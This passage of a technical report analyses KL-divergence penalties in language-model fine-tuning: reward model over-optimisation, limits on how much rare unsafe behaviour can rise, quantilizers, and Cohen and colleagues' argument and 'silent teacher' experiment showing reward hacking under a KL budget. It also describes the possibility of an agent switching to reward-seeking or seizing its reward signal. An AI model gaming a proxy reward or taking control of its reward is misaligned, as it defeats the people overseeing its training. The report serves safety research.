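The square-root law alone doesn't explain why true quality would ever fall. Suppose proxy reward and true reward are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. Tilting by the proxy then raises true reward by ρσ√(2K), where σ is now the standard deviation of true reward. With a correlation of 0.7, 8 nats of KL raise true reward by 2.8σ, rather than the 4σ a perfect proxy would give. Noise in the proxy shrinks the gain, but true reward keeps rising with K. It can fall only if the relation between proxy and true reward changes as the policy moves.

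Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment on this question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

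In both cases gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while proxy reward kept climbing. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL, two curves fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − γ · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − γ · log d)

The constants α and γ depend on the proxy and on the method. (Gao and colleagues write β for γ, but this report uses β for the penalty coefficient.) The α term is the square-root law, and the γ term is the damage that builds up with distance. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to the reference model's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1) and returns to the reference model's level at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak.

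The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still predicted the gold reward well when they extended n to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they doubt that it holds close to the reference model. Both curves are empirical fits without a derivation. Mroueh later proved an upper bound of a similar shape for the tilt, with a square-root gain minus a loss proportional to a KL divergence. The proof assumes that the proxy overestimates true reward by an amount that grows with the divergence, so it shows how overestimation could cause the fall but doesn't explain why the proxy overestimates.

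Larger proxies made γ smaller, and gold reward peaked higher. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size, so the whole benefit of a larger proxy came from the smaller γ. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times had no effect on gold reward, whereas four times as much new data improved it substantially. A larger policy made surprisingly little difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

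One example from the paper shows over-optimisation on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score fell to −0.34. Single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. With n = 30,000, the top answer for this riddle was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

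Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after extra length stops helping. They also note that their design leaves out errors in human labels, because it defines true quality as the gold model's score.

### Other shapes of the curve

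The same pattern appears with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions, using a written list of grading criteria as the source of reward. On a different set of medical questions, the policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%.

True quality does not always fall, though. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, yet gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy whose error is the same for every response, which does no harm because it ranks responses exactly as the true reward does. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on sampling methods, in which true reward can rise throughout,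 rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

True quality may have fallen immediately in *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33%. The logged KL stayed below 0.01 nats, which is too small to account for the full drop if it measures whole responses. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the √(K/2) limit applies. At the logged values of 0.0009 and 0.007 nats, accuracy could differ from the reference model's by at most 2 and 6 percentage points, so the two checkpoints could differ from each other by at most 8 points, yet the measured drop was 17. Part of the drop may be noise from the small test set. The KL values are also approximations from training batches and may be averages per token. The study is therefore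 good evidence of an early decline, but not of how much KL the decline took.

The quality of the proxy matters for best-of-n as well. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, sampled responses from a model with 1 billion parameters and selected among them with either a strong or a weak reward model. With the weak one, quality fell when the number of samples was large. It fell less when they picked a response at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/β), instead of always taking the top-scoring one. In their upper bound on the gain in true reward, a smaller β makes selection sharper, which raises the gain that an accurate proxy would allow but also increases the effect of the proxy's errors. An intermediate β may therefore work best for a given number of samples.

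### The explicit penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs, including those behind their well-known curves. In a separate experiment, they varied the penalty and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model. A penalised run settled at some KL, and its gold reward there was about the same as an unpenalised run's when it passed that KL. The penalty's effect was "akin to early stopping", which means ending a run before it goes too far.

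At a given KL, penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones, but their gold reward was not measurably higher. We would expect the higher proxy reward, because the penalty discourages movement away from the reference model that doesn't raise the proxy.

Gao and colleagues saw some evidence that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that also separately penalises moving away from a *recent* version of the policy. This slows the growth of KL from the reference model, and they could not explain why it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher explicit penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL but requires more training steps.

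Even if the penalty only acts as early stopping, it is useful when nobody can measure true reward during training, because the policy settles at some distance from the reference model without anyone choosing when to stop. Developers still need to choose β so that this distance is short of the peak in true reward, and they can't tell where that peak is from the proxy reward curve.

### How the budget depends on the amount of preference data

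Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but they had no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model of preference tuning. The model has a large collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable as answers. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and must use them to pick good answers to new prompts. For any method of doing so within a KL budget K,

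gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The fraction p represents how well preference data carries over from one prompt to another. If p is large, a response from the comparisons is often a candidate answer to a new prompt, but if p is tiny, most comparisons are irrelevant to any particular prompt.

The proof sets two limits on the gain, and the smaller one applies. The KL budget limits the gain to σ√(2K), by the Donsker-Varadhan argument. The second limit comes from the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so picking one of those yields only the average reward. At best, a developer can find the top response among about 2pM candidates, and the expected maximum of that many Gaussian draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 · log(1 + 2pM)). This second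 limit holds even if the comparisons contain no errors.

Aouad and colleagues also showed that a developer can come close to the limit. The developer takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair once, which uses the M comparisons and gives a full ranking. Choosing by this ranking achieves a gain of the same form as the limit, with √M in place of M inside the logarithm. Since log √M is half of log M, the limit is at most about √2 times this gain when the budget and the dataset are large. Noisy labels don't change the upper limit, and a developer can still achieve the same growth rate.

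With p set to 0.01 purely for illustration, the limits are:

| Comparisons (M) | Largest useful KL budget, log(1 + 2pM) | Upper limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 nats | 2.3σ |
| 6,000 | 4.8 nats | 3.1σ |
| 60,000 | 7.1 nats | 3.8σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |

Aouad and colleagues therefore propose that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once the dataset is large, ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The rule gives the rate of growth but not the starting point, because p is an idealisation that nobody measures for a real dataset. A developer would still need to find a good budget for one dataset by checking true quality at several values of KL, and could then adjust it as the dataset grows.

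To test the theory, the researchers repeated Gao and colleagues' design on a larger scale. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, a reference model wrote 8,192 responses. The researchers applied best-of-n and the exponential tilt to these responses and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy.

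This peak grew with √(log M), as the theory predicts. When the labels contained no noise, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variance across training-set sizes. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The evidence for √(log M) over plain log M is weaker. Without noise, √(log M) fitted better by a statistically significant margin for the two larger proxies, but for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost equally well, at 99.0% compared with 99.2%. With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, both formulas accounted for roughly 95% to 96%.

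The gold rewards weren't Gaussian. On the four prompts the researchers examined, the tail of low scores was longer than the tail of high ones, so the fit doesn't depend on the exact shape the theory assumes. But the fits are for the peak's height, not the KL at which it occurred, so they support the budget rule only indirectly. The experiment used no reinforcement learning or human labels, both of which Aouad and colleagues name as next steps.

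The theory explains why true reward has an upper limit, but not why it falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy is the expected true reward given the data, so any policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward. Using too much KL would then waste effort without lowering quality. Trained reward models are not this well calibrated. They give high scores to some responses they have learned little about, and optimisation makes those responses more likely.

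### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimisation

Gao and colleagues found that the same KL can reflect different amounts of optimization against the proxy, depending on the method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also far more before gold reward began to fall. The KL of best-of-n grows only with log n, because every response comes from the reference model. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the last step produced, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

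Much of the difference can come from changes that don't affect reward. Suppose a model has ten independent choices of wording, each with two equally likely options that the reward model scores the same. If training happens to make the model always pick the same option for each choice, the policy moves 10 · log 2, or 6.9 nats, from the reference model and gains no reward, so all 6.9 nats are excess in the Pythagorean identity. Best-of-1,000 gains more than 3σ with a smaller KL divergence.

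Methods gain different amounts of reward from the same KL, even when none of that KL comes from changes unrelated to reward. With Gaussian rewards and a KL of 1.84 nats, the tilt gains 1.92σ and best-of-16 gains 1.77σ. Filtering the reference model's responses with a fixed reward threshold gains 1.52σ at the same KL, which corresponds to accepting the top 16% of responses.

The point at which true quality falls also depends on the method. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a method that keeps the policy where the reward model has training data, rather than close to the reference model. Gold reward held up at KL divergences larger than those at which KL-penalised runs failed. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, steered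 training towards policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. This outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments without holding the policy close to its starting point.

KL is still a useful scale for a single method with fixed settings, and Gao and colleagues found smooth, predictable curves along it. They found that proxy reward was a better scale for comparing methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning were much more similar, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold and later reached a higher peak. A KL budget that worked for best-of-n therefore can't be assumed to work for reinforcement learning, where the same number of nats may mean much less optimisation.

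## What does a small KL guarantee about unsafe behaviour?

For safety, the average quality of a policy's responses often matters less than how frequently it does something rare and harmful, such as deleting a user's files. A KL budget limits that frequency only loosely. If the reference model does something once in a million responses, a policy one nat away can do it in nearly one response out of ten.

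### The limit for a single event

Fix a prompt and choose any set of responses, such as those a judge would call unsafe. The event is that a model's response falls in this set. Let p be its probability under the reference model and q its probability under the policy. The two-outcome KL between these probabilities is

KL(q ‖ p) = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q) / (1 − p)]

If the policy is within K nats of the reference model, then KL(q ‖ p) is at most K.

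To prove this, treat each model as first choosing whether the event happens and then choosing a response from the matching group. The chain rule that splits a response's KL into tokens also applies to these two steps:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ p) + q · (KL within the event) + (1 − q) · (KL outside the event)

The last two terms compare the models' relative probabilities within each group. Neither can be negative, so dropping them leaves the limit. This is a case of the data processing inequality, by which grouping outcomes never increases a KL divergence.

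A policy reaches the limit exactly if it makes the event more likely but keeps the reference model's relative probabilities within each group, because both dropped terms are then zero. The exponential tilt does this when the reward is 1 for the event and 0 otherwise.

For an event with a reference probability of one in a million, the limits are:

| KL from the reference model | Highest possible probability of the event |
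|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 10 nats | 76% |
| 13.8 nats | 100% |

The last row follows from setting q to 1, which makes the two-outcome KL equal to log(1/p).

The limit is loose because KL is an average of log ratios. In the worst case for a KL of one nat, the event has become 95,000 times as likely, a log ratio of 11.5 nats. But the policy produces the event in only 9.5% of its responses, so the event adds 1.09 nats to the average. The other responses have become slightly less likely and subtract 0.09 nats.

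A simpler and slightly weaker limit is q ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p). Since p appears only inside a logarithm, starting from a much rarer event lowers the limit only a little. With a KL of one nat, a one-in-a-billion event can still reach a probability of 5.9%.

The √(K/2) limit from the previous section also applies here, because the probability of an event is the average of a score that is always 0 or 1. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use it to bound how often a policy gives wrong answers that an automatic checker accepts. For rare events, the √(K/2) limit is far weaker than the two-outcome limit. At a KL of 0.1 nats, it allows a rise of 22 percentage points, while the two-outcome limit allows 1.2.

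Developers also rarely know that p is as low as one in a million. If none of 3,000 sampled responses is unsafe, the usual 95% upper confidence bound on p is about one in 1,000. If p is that high, a KL of one nat allows the tuned model to produce unsafe responses with a probability of up to 22%.

### Limits on the probability ratio

A stronger guarantee limits how many times more likely any response can become. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a design with this property. The quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction of some base distribution, such as the actions a person might take.

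A quantilizer that uses the top 10% makes each action either ten times as likely as under the base distribution or impossible (apart from ties at the cutoff), so no event can become more than ten times as likely. It follows that, for any non-negative measure of harm, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

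A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction f of the base distribution has a KL of log(1/f), so at one nat it keeps the top 37%. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 2.7 in a million, while another policy with the same KL could raise it to 95,000 in a million.

The difference matters most when the harm is very large. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference model and would do a billion units of damage, so the expected damage is one unit. At one nat, the quantilizer's expected damage is at most 2.7 units, while an arbitrary policy's could be 59 million.

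Best-of-n sampling and the filtered model also limit how many times more likely an unsafe response can become. Best-of-n can return an unsafe response only if at least one of its n draws is unsafe, so the probability is at most n times that of a single draw from the reference model. The filtered model multiplies any event's probability by at most 1/a, where a is the acceptance rate.

| Policy | KL from the reference model | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event | Highest for any policy with the same KL |
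|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, top 37% | 1 nat | 2.7 in a million | 9.5% |
| Best-of-16 | at most 1.84 nats | 16 in a million | 16.5% |
| Filtered model, 10% acceptance | 2.30 nats | 10 in a million | 20% |

The exponential tilt has a ratio limit when the reward is bounded. It multiplies the probability of a response by exp(r/β)/Z, and Z is at least exp(lowest reward/β), so the factor is at most exp(reward range/β). For rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 7.4 at a β of 0.5 and about 22,000 at a β of 0.1. With a checker's reward, the factor also stays below 1/a, however small β is. Mroueh notes that most learned reward models can output a score of any size. With these models, the tilt has no ratio limit unless the developer restricts the scores to a fixed range.

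Ratio limits also have weaknesses. The limits multiply over a series of choices, so if an agent picks from the top 10% separately at each of six steps, a particular sequence of actions can become a million times as likely. MIRI lists repeated decisions as a setting in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly, along with settings in which ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly.

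The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, assumes that people who write a reward function may forget some failures, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. If ordinary behaviour already includes serious harms that the reward leaves out, a quantilizer can make those harms more common.

### Which limit survives imperfect training?

A developer who runs best-of-n or a filter by sampling from the reference model keeps the ratio limit exactly, but training a network to imitate the same distribution doesn't preserve it. An update that raises the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others, including some that never came up in training, and nothing keeps each of those changes below a factor of exp(reward range/β).

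The two-outcome limit holds for any policy, however it was produced, as long as the developer knows its KL. The penalty provides a ceiling on that KL. If a policy's penalised score is at least as high as the reference model's, its gain in average reward must cover the penalty, so

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ (gain in average reward) / β

Moya and colleagues derive this for an idealised run that starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient, because the penalised score never falls in such a run. Real training is noisier, but a developer can check whether the final policy's penalised score is at least as high as the reference model's.

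This ceiling can be high. With a β of 0.1, a policy that raises its acceptance rate from 10% to 90% may be as far as 8 nats from the reference model. At that distance, an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model could have a 63% chance under the policy. Filtering the reference model's outputs instead could raise the event's probability to no more than ten in a million.

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, measured how closely a trained model follows the tilt. They trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on two tasks, one with eight safety tests to choose from and one with twelve checkpoints in a physics problem. They grouped the model's responses by the choice made and compared each group's probability with the value predicted by tilting the original model's probabilities. The predicted and measured changes had correlations of 0.76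 and 0.89, but the model moved only about as far as the tilt predicts at three times the nominal β. The agreement is fairly good for common choices, but it provides little evidence about events too rare to appear in the samples.

Research on copyright offers a guarantee between the two kinds. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" one trained without access to a given work. Suppose the log ratio for a sampled response stays within a fraction ε of its average, except with probability δ. Then, in nats,

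q ≤ exp((1 + ε) · K) · p + δ

The first term limits the ratio, and δ covers the exceptions. In the table's worst case at a KL of one nat, 9.5% of samples have a log ratio of 11.5 nats. δ is therefore at least 9.5% unless ε is very large, and the formula gives no better guarantee than before. This makes the spread of log ratios across samples more informative than their average, although a sample of 10,000 responses will probably miss exceptions rarer than about one in 10,000.

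Limiting the largest log ratio instead of the average removes δ. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) uses the largest log ratio, called the maximum KL divergence, for the same copyright guarantee.

### The reference model's own faults

All these limits are relative to the reference model's behaviour. They rule out a response completely only if the reference model gives it zero probability, which never happens in standard language models because their token probabilities come from a softmax function.

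The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the reference model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested several training stages of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a benchmark of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39% of the requests, and a version fine-tuned on instructions did so for 3%. A policy that averages 0.1 nats of KL from its reference on these requests could have an unsafe rate anywhere from 18% to 61% if the reference is the base model, and from 0% to 13% if it is the fine-tuned one.

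Closeness also preserves faults. The lower limit of 18% means that a policy within 0.1 nats of the base model can't become safe on these requests. *Safety Instincts* (2025) reports a similar effect in a model trained to resist attacks. The model withstood 93.6% of attacks with a β of 0.01 and 99.7% with a β of 0.0001. The weaker penalty also lowered scores by 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 points on a coding benchmark.

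Staying close to the reference model can also make safety training less durable. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), policies that moved further from the reference model during safety training scored higher on safety after later fine-tuning on other tasks. This result applies only up to a threshold, because the researchers considered only KL values that kept the policy helpful and its outputs varied.

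Moya and colleagues point out that a KL limit restricts how much the probability of an accepted error can change, but not whether it rises or falls. The limit implies a low error rate only if both the KL and the reference model's own error rate are small. They also analyse a related penalty, which pulls the relative probability of two accepted answers back to its value under the reference model. If the policy already favours the correct answer more than the reference model does, this penalty makes errors more common.

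### Averages over prompts

The derivation has used a single prompt, but training averages the KL over many. As Moya and colleagues observe, both models receive the same prompts, so the average KL is also the divergence between two distributions over prompt-response pairs. The event limit therefore applies to rates averaged over the training prompts and constrains the rate on any one prompt much less. If one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a cyberattack and the average KL is 0.01 nats, the KL on that prompt could be as high as 100 nats.

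The average KL on the training prompts does not limit how much the model's answer can change on a prompt outside the training distribution. Latif and colleagues explain why by looking at small changes to a model's parameters. For these changes, the KL on the training prompts depends on how much the change affects the answers to those prompts, as measured by Fisher information. A change that barely affects those answers adds almost nothing to the KL, even if it greatly alters the answer to some other request.

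Their own experiment shows how easily KL can be measured under the wrong conditions. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to be safer, using a KL penalty and a system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests. The logged KL stayed below about 0.0019 nats. When they tested the model without the system prompt, as most users would run it, the unsafe rate was 15.3%, compared with 15.4% before training. The small KL can't explain the unchanged rate, because they measured the KL only with the system prompt present.

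Even with the system prompt, the logged value guarantees little. If it is an average per token, a typical response of about 770 tokens could have a KL of nearly 1.5 nats, which is enough for the probability of a behaviour to change by more than 75 percentage points. The logged value is also only a rough estimate of the KL, because the training code sampled responses at a reduced temperature but computed the divergence from the unadjusted probabilities.

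The reference model's unsafe rate also depends on how it is run. Latif and colleagues found that turning on the reasoning mode of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters raised its rate of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8%, without changing its weights. For the fine-tuned OLMo model, raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 increased the rate on one benchmark from 3.4% to 8.3%. A value of p measured in one setting may therefore be wrong in another, in which case any limit calculated from it will also be wrong.

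### Spending the budget in a few tokens

KL adds up over a response, but a harmful change may account for only a small part of the total. Suppose the reference model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and otherwise begins with "Sure" and complies. A policy that always begins with "Sure" and then continues exactly as the reference model would has a KL of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the reference. Over 1,000 tokens, that averages less than 0.005 nats per token. The example is fairly realistic, since Latif and colleagues cite earlier work showing that safety training can act mainly on a response's opening tokens.

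Developers can limit the KL at each token as well as in total. With a cap of 0.1 nats per token, the policy in this example could begin with "Sure" at most 8% of the time. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) uses such caps to stop a language model from copying books. At each token, it mixes the predictions of a capable but "risky" model with those of a "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text, and keeps the mixture within a set KL of the safe model. By the chain rule, the token limits add up to a limit on the KL of the whole response.

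When the risky model recites a memorised passage, its KL from the safe model tends to jump at individual tokens, and the copying tends to begin early in the response. He et al. compared several ways of allocating the same total KL budget. One method let the risky model write freely until the budget ran out, then switched to the safe model. This gave a worse trade-off between copying and text quality than releasing the budget gradually and saving what earlier tokens left unused. A fixed cap on every token also did worse than the gradual method, because it couldn't save budget from tokens where the two models agreed.

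Even the smallest setting, 0.1 nats per token, allows a total of 20 nats over 200 tokens. That limit can still restrict verbatim copying, because a long passage may be extremely improbable under the safe model. If that model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 5%, the whole passage has a surprisal of 150 nats, and a policy with a budget of 20 nats can reproduce it at most about 14% of the time. But a harmful response that the reference model gives once in a million times has a surprisal of only 13.8 nats, so the same budget would let a policy give it every time.

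## What if the reference model only imitates people we trust?

A KL limit is only as safe as the reference model. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the limit isn't made safe by having the reference model imitate people who would never do the harmful thing. A careful imitator is uncertain about what those people would do in new situations, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take, and reinforcement learning can make those actions more likely.

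### Two small divergences can hide an infinite one

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns each within 5 km of a third are within 10 km of each other. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, and an imitator trained on a limited record of their choices presses it 0.5% of the time. KL(person ‖ imitator) is −log 0.995, or 0.005 nats. If a policy is identical to the imitator, KL(policy ‖ imitator) is zero, but KL(policy ‖ person) is infinite because the policy sometimes presses the button and the person never does. A policy allowed a KL of one nat from the imitator could press the button up to 30% of the time. Cohen and colleagues use a similar two-outcome example to show that KL(person ‖ imitator) and KL(policy ‖ imitator) can be as small as we like while KL(policy ‖ person) is infinite.

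Splitting the log ratio shows where the gap comes from:

KL(policy ‖ person) = KL(policy ‖ imitator) + average of log[imitator(y) / person(y)]

The average is over the policy's responses. The penalty controls the first term on the right. The second term measures how much the imitator overestimates the person's probabilities for the responses the policy gives. Training on demonstrations doesn't control this term, because it minimises KL(person ‖ imitator), which averages over the person's responses.

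### The cost of switching to a simple strategy

The main theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 has low complexity, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. The complexity of an event is the length of the shortest program that recognises it. Complexity is usually written as K, but K is already the KL budget, so C stands for complexity here.

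The imitator in the theorem uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. It considers every program that might be generating the data, gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. After it observes trusted people, it predicts using a weighted mixture of all the programs that could describe them.

Now suppose something unprecedented happens, meaning an event E that has never occurred in the recorded history. The record shows how people behaved before E, but a program that copies them until E and then maximises reward fits it equally well. For any expected reward v below the maximum, Cohen and colleagues show that some policy earns more than v after E and satisfies

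KL(policy ‖ imitator) < [C(U) + C(E) + C(s) + d] · log 2

U is the reward function, and s is v multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, which the program needs in order to know when to stop searching. The constant d covers the code for the search itself. (The printed theorem divides by log 2, but the proof gives this tighter form in nats.)

The proof takes any program in the mixture and adds at most Δ bits of code, where Δ is the sum in brackets. The new program behaves identically until E and then follows the reward-seeking policy. Its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's, and earlier data doesn't change that ratio because both programs make the same predictions until E. Since every program has a modified version, the modified programs together hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the weight when E occurs. The imitator therefore gives any sequence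 of the policy's actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability the policy gives it. The log ratio is at most Δ · log 2 for every sequence, and so is its average, the KL. A cap of Δ · log 2 or more on the largest log ratio would also allow this policy.

The bound doesn't depend on how safe the people were or how long the policy runs after the switch. This matters if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because an agent can secure it only by taking control of its own reward signal. Cohen and colleagues assume this is true in some settings. If the KL budget is at least Δ · log 2, the best policy within it also earns more than v.

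The same imitator would rarely behave this way without optimisation. If Δ is 100 bits, the guaranteed share of the mixture is about one in 10³⁰. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects several arguments that advanced imitation of humans would by itself threaten extinction.

The KL divergence in the theorem may be large by the standards of short responses. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the switch could add up to 693 nats, far more than the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for. But the switch adds this divergence only once. An agent with a KL budget of 0.1 nats per token could save up 693 nats in about 7,000 tokens by copying the imitator exactly until E occurred.

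### Why more data barely helps

More data makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but it affects the bound mainly by leaving fewer simple events that are still unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in a person's second month of life with the simplest new event last month. The later event takes longer to describe, but this complexity grows extremely slowly. They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

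The proof uses events of the form "step T has arrived", since some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Such an event could be extremely far in the future, so the result has little bearing on any particular agent's lifetime. A more practical version uses ordinary step numbers, which take roughly log₂ T bits to write down, or about 30 bits after a billion steps. Ten times as much experience adds only about 3.3 bits, or 2.3 nats, to the KL divergence from waiting for the next step and then switching.

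Total variation distance is a worse constraint than KL. It is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the reward-maximising policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the flawed reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person. With a limit of 0.01, a policy can move 1% of its probability to an action the person would never take, whereas the same change would make the KL from a perfect copy infinite.

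### The silent teacher

To look for the effect in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, generated the student's lines and was also the teacher's reference model. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

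The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a value that worked. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. They therefore built a network that enforced a total KL budget for each episode, and gradually raised the budget to 10 or 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty replies use few tokens, so an episode could fit many of these rewards. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but it still used almost all of that budget to move towards silence.

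GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, and usually preferred the teacher that had undergone less optimisation:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat policy | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat policy | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat policies | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

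### Why longer episodes didn't dilute the effect

The researchers also retrained the policies on 512-token episodes with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average KL per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although one might expect a lower average to make the teacher behave more like the base model.

Most of the KL came from the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several silent turns, the base model gives a high probability to another one, so continuing the pattern adds little KL. A longer episode therefore adds more text after the switch without adding much to the total. A limit of 20 nats over 512 tokens and one of 10 nats over 256 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token, but the first allows a more complete switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total KL rather than KL per token.

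### How far the evidence reaches

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The argument has four steps: (1) a Bayesian imitator gives some probability to actions people would never take; (2) reinforcement learning can exploit this; (3) nearly optimal strategies have short descriptions; and (4) the imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour. Cohen and colleagues say they didn't verify the third step. Silence was probably optimal for this reward, but its simplicity didn't come from being optimal.

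It is also unclear how often the people being imitated stayed silent. The researchers find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher who repeatedly gave no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat policy was more than 10 nats from the people who produced the data. But nobody measured this, and web text includes blank templates and broken transcripts, so the base model may have learned silent dialogue from real examples. More generally, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a pretrained model predicts whatever its data collection picks up, which can include the output of other AI systems.

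The experiment was small, with three policies at 20 nats and three at 10, after the researchers discarded a fourth that had learned too little. For each policy, they trained only one layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. The student's replies were almost deterministic, which may have made mutual silence easier to sustain. The result, a rude teacher, was also harmless.

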